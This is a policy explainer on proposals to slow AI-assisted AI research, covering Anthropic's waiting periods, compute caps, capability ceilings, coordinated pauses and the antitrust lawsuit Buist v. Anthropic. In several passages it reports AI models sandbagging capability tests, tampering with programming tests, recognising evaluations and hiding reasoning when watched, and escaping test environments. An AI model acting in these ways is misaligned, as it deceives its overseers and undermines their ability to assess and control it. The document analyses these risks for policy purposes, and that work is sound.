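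Outsiders cannot check the delay. As Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, nobody will see the day training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on October 26, provides some indirect evidence. In it, the company disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something.

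But starting six weeks later does not necessarily delay the next model by six weeks, because researchers can use the time to improve the recipe. To know how much the delay slowed progress, outsiders would need to see what the company did with its chips and staff during it.

Amodei hopes that voluntary steps will spread through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's prompt promise to admit evaluators fits this account. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that Anthropic needs to be near the front for its example to influence others, but that its efforts to stay there push rivals to go faster too.

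### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies steer the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through scare tactics. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes a post he wrote after the June essay, in which he accused the company of warning about the end of humanity, racing ahead anyway, and in effect asking the government "to save us from... you". *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* argues that a company already earning billions would keep earning them while its competitors paused.

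Like Le Pogam, Tech Trenches expects the rules to favor incumbents. Anthropic, which has just listed in an $81 billion offering, can afford government tests, a resident evaluator and a waiting period, but a lab trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with a fraction of the money.

Anthropic's main defense is that small companies would be exempt. According to The Decoder, the framework Anthropic published in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An ordinary start-up falls far below these thresholds. But the rules would burden wealthy challengers at about the time they began to threaten the leaders. This objection is reasonable, though narrower than the one Sacks makes.

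Some of Amodei's November proposals are also hard to explain as regulatory capture. A company seeking protection would normally want one lenient federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and companies that comply with the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

However, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October would have limited the government's power to halt AI models. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the text leaked, an Anthropic policy lead said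 the company would revise the part about state law.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but thinks people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he proposes, as a fair test, that someone write the strong bill the November essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicts that the company will keep opposing such laws.

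Gary Marcus, a researcher and longtime critic of the industry, said in June that Anthropic wanted people to discuss slowing down but did not plan to do it. He called this "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of the company's stock market listing. At that time Anthropic was offering to slow down only if every rival did the same, so the offer required no sacrifice. His description fits less well now. Besides the training delay, Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Still, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay and two more models in November. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning Amodei announced the delay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless.

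Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fear a form of regulatory capture that requires no bad motives. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so an agency that examined models one at a time could end up approving dangerous ones. The objection is strongest against the parts of Amodei's plan that depend on tests. A fixed waiting period does not require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is, although someone must still decide which models it applies to.

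### Demands for a stricter limit

The Future of Life Institute now also singles out recursive self-improvement. On September 28, in *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director Brakel (2026) called on governments to press companies to limit the practice immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had already made this demand. Brakel also wants governments to fund hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and he opposes any law that would protect AI companies from liability. He does not say which uses of AI a company would have to give up.

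Brakel was responding to "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a joint statement by several heads of state published on the Finnish president's website. He welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognized that companies could not manage the risks alone. World leaders had also called for an international institution to govern AI. Such an institution could eventually oversee a restraint agreement, but these leaders' support for human control does not limit how much AI developers may use in research.

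In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. This goes further than the 2023 letter, which called for a pause of only months. Democrats made gains in the November elections, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as power shifts in Washington. However, President Trump could veto a ban.

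Critics who hold this view consider Amodei's plan far too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from where it is today. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer waiting period unless its competitors do. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. His position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has criticized Alexander's argument.

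Amodei says he will not stop developing powerful AI because authoritarian states might build it first, it has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. The first reason applies only if some countries or companies do not join a pause, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If he would, he disagrees with advocates of a pause mainly about whether rivals can be trusted to join and comply. If he would not, advocates would also have to persuade him that the technology is too dangerous to build for now.

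## Designing a limit on the use of AI for AI research

Delaying a model's release to customers does little to slow AI-assisted AI development, because the company's own researchers can use the model in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore distinguishes release delays from limits on computing power or automated research, which do slow the growth of capabilities. To slow AI-assisted development, a rule has to cover a company's internal work. It can restrict which models researchers use, how many chips they have or which decisions they leave to AI, or it can stop development once a model becomes too capable.

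### Barring the most capable models from research

The most direct rule would set a capability level and bar developers from using any model above it for AI research. They could still build and sell such models. The feedback loop of AI improving AI would slow because researchers' tools would stop improving.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals written shortly after the July open letter, considers versions of this rule, including a ban on all AI help. It argues that one country could impose a permanent capability limit only if the limit was fairly high, because a low one would take away tools that developers already rely on while foreign rivals kept theirs.

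The rule depends on measuring ability correctly, but a company could train a model to do badly on tests of AI research, which is known as sandbagging. AI Futures thinks inspectors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by using AI auditors to search the company's work for signs of sandbagging.

It is harder to account for everything around the model. With better software tools, more time to reason or thousands of copies working together, a permitted model may do research that it could not do alone. Inspectors who test it once, by itself, would miss this.

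### The waiting period

The law Amodei proposes would keep a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" out of AI research for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could extend this wait substantially. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the law would make narrow exceptions for safety work.

Anthropic's own trial is a 14-day wait before it uses "each model that advances the frontier" to develop the next one, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. UA.News reports that Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. According to The Straits Times, he said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

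Suppose developers need each generation of models to build the next, but cannot use it for that until a waiting period ends. A 60-day wait then allows at most six generations a year (365 ÷ 60), a 90-day wait four, and a 14-day wait 26. A developer that takes four months per generation produces only three a year anyway, so these maximums matter only if AI shortens the cycle to a few weeks.

The wait slows research even when the cycle is longer, because researchers have to use the previous model in the meantime. Suppose the next generation requires 240 days of research by people working without AI. The newest model would double their pace, and the previous one makes them 1.6 times as fast. Without a rule, the work takes 120 days. With a 60-day wait, the team completes 96 of the 240 days of work using the older model and needs another 72 days with the newest, for a total of 132. The rule adds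 12 days, and a 14-day wait would add about three.

Now suppose the newest model speeds up research tenfold and its predecessor fourfold. Without a rule, the same work takes 24 days. With a 60-day wait, the older model does all of it in 60 days, two and a half times as long. The rule therefore has little effect while AI helps modestly, but a large effect if the loop of AI improving AI becomes fast.

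This second case also shows that six generations a year is not a strict maximum. If the older model were slightly better, the team would finish the next generation before it was allowed to use the newest one. A law could prevent this by also requiring a minimum time between generations, but Amodei has not proposed that.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports median estimates, with wide ranges, from a more detailed model by the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in force throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

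In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement happens once, and other research continues during it. A waiting period applies to every new model, so a short wait can gain more time than a longer one-off delay.

Lifland likes the idea of waiting periods but wants longer ones. He thinks developers need many years, not months, to make the risk very small, and he would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. Amodei rejects a pause, but the agency in his plan could lengthen the wait if 90 days proved too short. They disagree mostly about how long alignment research will take, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

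An earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project would let developers use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it this way, which would give society more time to respond. The delay would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own aims. The AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly might accept the rule too, since they would expect it to change little.

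### What counts as a new model

Developers can update a model every few weeks, so the law would need to say which updates start a new wait. If every update started one, researchers would always work with a version at least 60 days old. If only large improvements did, a company could avoid the wait by making a series of small ones. Lifland's estimates assume the rule applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. One solution is to compare each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that a series of small gains would eventually trigger a new wait.

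Another problem is that "the frontier" is ambiguous in the wording of Anthropic's trial. If it means the best model anywhere, a company slightly behind the leader could use each of its new models immediately. If it means the company's own best model, every developer would have to wait before using its new best model.

A waiting period that begins after training does not cover a half-trained model that is already useful for research. Developers also spend time testing a finished model before staff use it widely, so a 14-day wait may partly overlap with a delay that would have happened anyway. A company could get around the wait by using its new model to write training material for an older, permitted one. The older model would gain some of the newer one's abilities through distillation, so the law should treat the result as a new model.

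### Separating safety work from capability work

There is good reason to exempt safety work, since researchers looking for flaws in a new model or building systems to monitor it may need the best AI available. But much of this work also makes models more capable, as three hypothetical projects show.

In the first case, a model has learned to pass programming tests by tampering with them. Researchers use a newer model to find the cheating and design better rewards. This makes the model more honest, but also better at programming, because it now has to solve the problems.

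The second project studies how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, as in Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents. A reliable method would help people control AI that they cannot fully understand. It would also let developers train models on tasks too difficult for people to grade.

In the third case, a team builds a test of whether AI can do AI research without help. The team needs realistic research tasks and a program that grades the answers. A developer could use the same tasks and grader to train its next model to do research.

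A rule based on the researchers' purpose would allow all three projects, while a rule based on whether the results could improve future models would forbid them all. AI Futures expects most research to be a mixture, and regulators would know less about the research than the company they regulate.

AI Futures Project would make companies publish any work exempt from the limit, including the code and results. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors could let companies withhold code that reveals how a model is built. AI Futures Project would start by requiring companies to spend about 5 percent of their compute on this open safety research, then raise the share to perhaps 25 percent if the research advanced safety more than capability.

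Publication has two drawbacks. Safety researchers might avoid their company's real training code because they would have to reveal it, and experiments on a substitute may be less useful. Any capability insights they published would also reach developers outside the agreement.

A narrower exemption could depend on where the results go. Staff could use the new model to look for security holes or monitor other agents, but nothing it produced could go into the next training run. This would be easier to apply, but it would exclude some valuable work, such as improving the rewards in the first project.

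### Limiting chips and agents

A cap on compute would slow research whether people or AI did it. The cap can cover all the chips a company uses to run experiments and AI researchers and to train models. AI Futures Project instead proposes requiring companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to other uses. For example, a company might have to use 70 percent to serve outside customers and 25 percent for open safety research, which would leave 5 percent for improving capabilities. The company could still earn money from its existing models.

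Limiting research compute could slow AI progress substantially. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the research compute would take about six times as long to get through takeoff, the period of rapid progress as AI takes over AI research, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. The estimate assumes that the company cuts experiments, AI researchers and training runs equally, although it could probably reduce the slowdown by protecting whichever mattered most.

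*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies a gentler limit, slower growth in compute. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model assumes that better algorithms come from compute spent on experiments, so it rules out from the start a rapid acceleration driven by software alone, which is the danger that most worries supporters of a limit.

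Limiting only the number of AI agents would be weaker, because the company could move the freed chips to other research. It could also give the remaining agents a better model, and one good agent may accomplish more than several poor ones.

Developers could get around a compute cap by outsourcing work. Another firm could use a developer's model to generate training data, have this counted as ordinary customer use, and sell the data back. AI Futures would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei concedes in his September essay that limits on inputs may be "gameable".

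Another weakness of a fixed share of compute is that it gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, according to AI Futures' calculations. Extra time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research. AI Futures' nine-month waiting period would allow faster progress at first and slower progress later. A compute cap could have a similar effect if it became stricter as models improved.

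*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a tax that rises with a company's research compute, a hard cap on that compute, and a cap on each training run to make evasion harder. The caps are meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misaligned AI, and the tax for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt.

### Requiring human decisions

A law could prevent full recursive self-improvement by reserving certain decisions for people, such as whether to begin a large training run, change what the model is rewarded for, or let a new model do research. The risk assessments in Amodei's plan already create two points for such decisions, at the start of training and at the start of internal use.

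This slows the loop because people need time to understand what they are approving. If AI completes a round of research in three days and people take four more to study it, each round takes a week, and faster AI could never shorten a round to less than four days.

A rule requiring human approval of AI work fails when people approve work they have not understood. An engineer who has to approve 1,000 code changes in an eight-hour day has less than half a minute for each. Requiring approval only for major decisions would leave more time, but reviewers might still depend on summaries written by the AI they were supposed to check. Inspectors could test reviewers by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers catch.

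A required risk assessment has a similar weakness. Leading developers already test their models, and a company that writes a report only to satisfy the law can probably write one that passes. The assessment will slow development only if someone outside the company can reject it.

### A shared ceiling on capability

A capability ceiling would stop developers from building models above a certain level, however they did the research. *Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023) suggested a related limit, in which developers might agree to cap how much frontier capability grew each year. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, whereas satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties.

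OpenAI's 2026 proposal would instead set successive thresholds that developers could pass only with sufficient safeguards. Pachocki wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reports his argument that tests of particular tasks soon become too easy, while perplexity remains a stable measure of progress.

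The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a small drop can accompany a large gain in what a model can do. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main dataset and GPT-4 about 0.91, a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. With natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token, 0.76 to 47 percent and 0.70 to 50 percent.

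Pachocki acknowledges several problems with the measure. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief makes the same objection and that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy. Diario TI points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

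The most serious problem for a ceiling is that a model can become more capable while its score stays the same, for example when it is allowed to reason step by step before answering. A company at the ceiling could keep improving its model's reasoning without breaking a rule based on perplexity alone. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations as well, which would help, but developers would have to agree on those too. Amodei has welcomed the metric as a step toward a common measure of capability.

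OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor a model's behavior. Today's monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Pachocki gives a successor to these monitors as an example of a milestone for raising the ceiling. This ties the limit to a particular safety problem, but developers would still have to agree on how well the new monitors must work.

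In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards. A ceiling alone would not slow companies down, since they could race until they reached it. They could then keep collecting algorithmic insights and use them all when the ceiling rose.

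### Pausing when a model fails a test

Researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have worked out how several developers could pause together. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes the procedure:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and stop developing similar models.
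4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

In the loosest version of the scheme, each company, under public pressure, decides for itself whether to pause. In another, each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The companies could also make a formal agreement with one another, which would bind them more firmly but carry greater antitrust risk.

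Unlike a waiting period, this scheme does not delay work until a test finds danger, and then it can stop work completely. If the test covers the ability to automate AI research, a pause could begin before AI was improving AI very quickly. But the other developers have to decide whether their own models are "similar", and a company with a promising model has a strong reason to say no. Each developer also depends on the others to report failed tests honestly.

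A bad test could cause an unnecessary pause or miss a dangerous capability. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing each dangerous capability with a "limit eval", the hardest test that evaluators could run in principle. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. The equivalent for AI research might be completing a full research project without help. Such tests are slow and expensive, so Karnofsky suggests using them as a backstop and as a guide for designing cheaper ones.

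Even a realistic test may fail if the model recognizes it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An agreement therefore has to say what happens after an unclear result, because a model that hides its abilities will pass if only proof of danger triggers a pause.

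### Who decides when a limit begins

Developers' safety frameworks already contain capability thresholds, including some for AI research. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model would cross one of these thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company or speed up AI progress too much (NBC DFW, *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*). Anthropic would then add security protections before releasing the model. The company has since replaced that version of the policy. Such protections make a model harder to steal, but they do not stop its developer from using it to build the next model.

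The companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including detailed tests for warning signs, before it trained a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in 2025 without having published those tests. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked and that its policy did include capability thresholds for the fourth. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

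*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies should not decide alone what is safe enough, and that government, academia and civil society should help set and enforce the thresholds. The outside tests and the blocking agency in Anthropic's June 2026 proposals partly met this demand.

According to UA.News, Amodei's fifth principle is about slowing frontier AI development, either by limiting the compute that companies devote to capabilities or by blocking models that cross certain thresholds without adequate safety measures. He prefers the second option and would also let the agency set the thresholds. Lifland prefers compute caps.

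AI Futures Project admits that a well-run system based on risk would be better in theory, because it would let safe companies move faster and would reward safer but less efficient methods. The group imagines outside experts estimating each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, with a legal maximum of perhaps 1 percent a month, which it still considers enormously high.

But these estimates depend on judgment, so companies would press the experts to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Auditors can check a compute cap more objectively, and the same cap applies to every company. Until experts can estimate these risks more reliably, a compute cap seems safer, even though it also slows harmless research.

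The starting date matters as well. AI Futures is confident that strong limits would be worthwhile once AI fully automates software engineering, which it defines as the point at which companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether strong limits would already help, but they agree on trying moderate ones now so that governments and companies learn how to run them.

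*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns against pausing too early, because safety researchers would spend the extra time on weaker models and learn less about when the most dangerous period would come. It argues instead for caps or taxes that regulators can adjust. Waiting for a clear signal is also risky, because models may pass more dangerous thresholds while experts are still arguing about the first.

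Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the government define in advance when automated AI research poses severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, incentives would encourage it to move resources out of the riskiest research. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they want preparations that are useful either way.

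### Ending a limit

In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." A waiting period is the simplest limit to end, because it expires automatically for each model. An agency that can extend it should have to give reasons, since repeated extensions would turn the waiting period into a ban.

Limits that depend on safety research are harder to end. If OpenAI's ceiling stayed in place until better monitors existed, developers would have a strong reason to build them, but also a reason to declare success too soon. Setting the required performance in advance and letting outsiders run the tests would reduce that temptation. Neither step would help if the goal turned out to be impossible, so an agreement also needs a date on which its members review the goal.

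Ending a compute limit suddenly could undo much of its benefit, because companies could keep buying chips and thinking of experiments to run while the limit was in force. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that rapid progress would follow only if the restriction ended or failed suddenly and developers could largely catch up to where they would have been without it. Regulators could reduce this danger by raising the limit in steps and testing new models before each increase.

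## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making certain decisions jointly, including how much to produce. Developers that agree to slow down may therefore break the law, though a developer that slows down on its own does not break it.

If all the cement makers in a region agree to cut production by a tenth, cement becomes scarce and buyers pay more. AI developers compete largely by improving their models. If they agree to improve them more slowly, a customer who pays $20 a month will get a weaker model next year than they would have if the developers had kept competing, and no rival will offer a better one. This harms the customer even if the companies sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe.

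American authorities have challenged this kind of agreement before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest US carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled that year, so no court ruled on the accusation.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Taken literally, this would ban ordinary business contracts, so courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints.

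Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then point to a competitive benefit, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit.

A few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se. This means judges condemn them without hearing any justification, because they almost always harm buyers.

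Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about limits on televised college football, in which the Supreme Court wrote that judges ordinarily treat limits on output as illegal per se. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case because teams cannot offer a sport without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck down the limits. AI developers could not easily argue for the rule of reason on the same grounds, since each can sell a model without its rivals' help.

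The developers could argue instead that their agreement is too new for per se treatment, which judges generally reserve for kinds of agreement they know well. Judges have little experience with limits on AI research. A waiting period before a new model can be used to help build its successor would also leave each company free to sell as much as it liked at any price. Plaintiffs would answer that an agreement not to use the best research tools is an agreement to make less progress. That answer is strong because supporters of waiting periods say they want slower progress.

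### Safety as a justification

Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good, and that an industry could not escape the law by claiming to be an exception. In 1986 the Court rejected a similar defense from dentists who said they were protecting patients by jointly refusing to send X-rays to insurers.

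Companies can still argue that working together on safety improves competition. For example, customers cannot easily tell which of two models is safer, so a common test could help them choose and reward the more careful developer. But this argument supports a shared test better than an agreed limit on the pace of development. It also applies less well to the harms that most worry supporters of restraint, such as an engineered pandemic, because those would fall mainly on people who never bought anything from the companies.

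Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because these harms could be catastrophic. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the business lobby, warns that if judges let safety outweigh harm to competition, other industries could ask them to weigh other social goals too.

Companies have to take even an uncertain antitrust risk seriously because the penalties are large. A successful private plaintiff recovers three times the damages. If 50 million subscribers each overpaid by one dollar a month for a year, the damages would be $600 million and the award $1.8 billion, and any one of the companies could have to pay all of it. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, although it usually reserves them for deliberate price-fixing and similar schemes.

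### Four ways of slowing down

The legal risk depends on how the companies coordinate, and it is smallest when each one decides for itself. Competitors may legally watch and copy one another. If Anthropic keeps a new model out of research for 14 days and a rival later does the same because it seems wise, the two have not agreed on anything.

The antitrust risk grows when a company offers to slow down only if its rivals do, as Anthropic did in June. A rival that then slows down may appear to have accepted the offer, and courts can infer an agreement from conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, has also brought cases over offers to collude that nobody accepted. A promise to slow down unconditionally is therefore legally safer, but it is the promise companies are least willing to make because their rivals may not follow.

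Sharing technical safety information also carries fairly little antitrust risk. Developers can tell one another how an agent escaped from a test environment, which prompts defeat a safeguard, or how to detect an attack. A legal analysis on Mondaq treats discussions of model capabilities, release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation as riskier. It advises companies to define the collaboration narrowly and keep making their own decisions. A meeting about a security hole can therefore become risky if someone mentions that the hole will delay their company's next model.

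A joint pause that begins when a model fails an independent test is harder to defend. Felstead considers separate contracts with a shared auditor more defensible than a formal pact. But if one company's failed test also stops its competitors' work, the contracts together still restrict output. In other industries, courts have found conspiracies where competitors made separate deals with one partner, each knowing the others were doing the same.

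The companies could lower the antitrust risk by having a failed test stop only the model that failed. Each developer would then be buying an inspection of its own product. However, its rivals could continue with similar models, which is the problem a joint pause is meant to solve. More broadly, Felstead notes that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause work, but also give a court evidence of the agreement and its terms.

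A fixed limit that the companies set themselves carries the most antitrust risk. Suppose four developers sign a contract to wait 90 days before using any new model for research. The contract proves that they agreed, the limit applies whether or not a model is dangerous, and nobody outside the group has approved it. Developers could face the same risk if they adopted common capability limits, as OpenAI proposes, without a law. Amodei's proposed waiting period would not create this risk, because he wants Congress to impose it.

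### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers have already sued over the alleged slowdown. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI). The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They seek triple damages and an injunction against the alleged agreement.

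Their complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. It alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on press reports and public statements by named executives, and cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

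The order of events is central to the plaintiffs' argument that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

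The plaintiffs also trace the coordination to the July open letter by employees of AI companies, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object if each company slows down by itself for safety. They also do not claim that the danger is invented. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among for-profit companies control its safety. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports the complaint's argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous."

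The agreement itself will probably be the hardest thing to prove. Since the Supreme Court decided *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. The September statements set no rate of progress, no date and no penalty. Musk's "Dario is right" may only express an opinion. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows direct contact, but the companies may have been discussing security or testing. Anthropic also released a new model ten days after the essay, which would be unusual for a company that had agreed to slow down.

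To win damages, the plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. They would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement and how much less the actual models were worth. That is difficult because the alleged agreement was less than a week old when they sued. An injunction requires only a threat of harm, so it may be easier to win.

Antitrust law allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The July letter was a request for government support, so it is weak evidence of a private cartel. OpenAI's November proposal is for developers to agree on common limits, so it may turn out to be better evidence, although nobody has set those limits yet.

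The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to split off the claims against it and move them to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on October 27 (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16 the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision is procedural and gives little indication of whether the plaintiffs will win. In another California case, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over its cloud deal with OpenAI. The judge refused to order arbitration but still dismissed the antitrust claim (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

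Developers also face a lawsuit that demands the opposite. On November 12, nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control. The defendants are Meta and the four companies in *Buist* (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If the nonprofits won, the companies would be slowing down under a court order, so *Buist* would not prevent it.

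### Do developers need an exemption?

In his September essay, Amodei wanted the government to mediate between developers or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The waiver would let engineers compare safeguards without fear of antitrust liability, while the exemption would let the leading companies decide how fast their industry improves.

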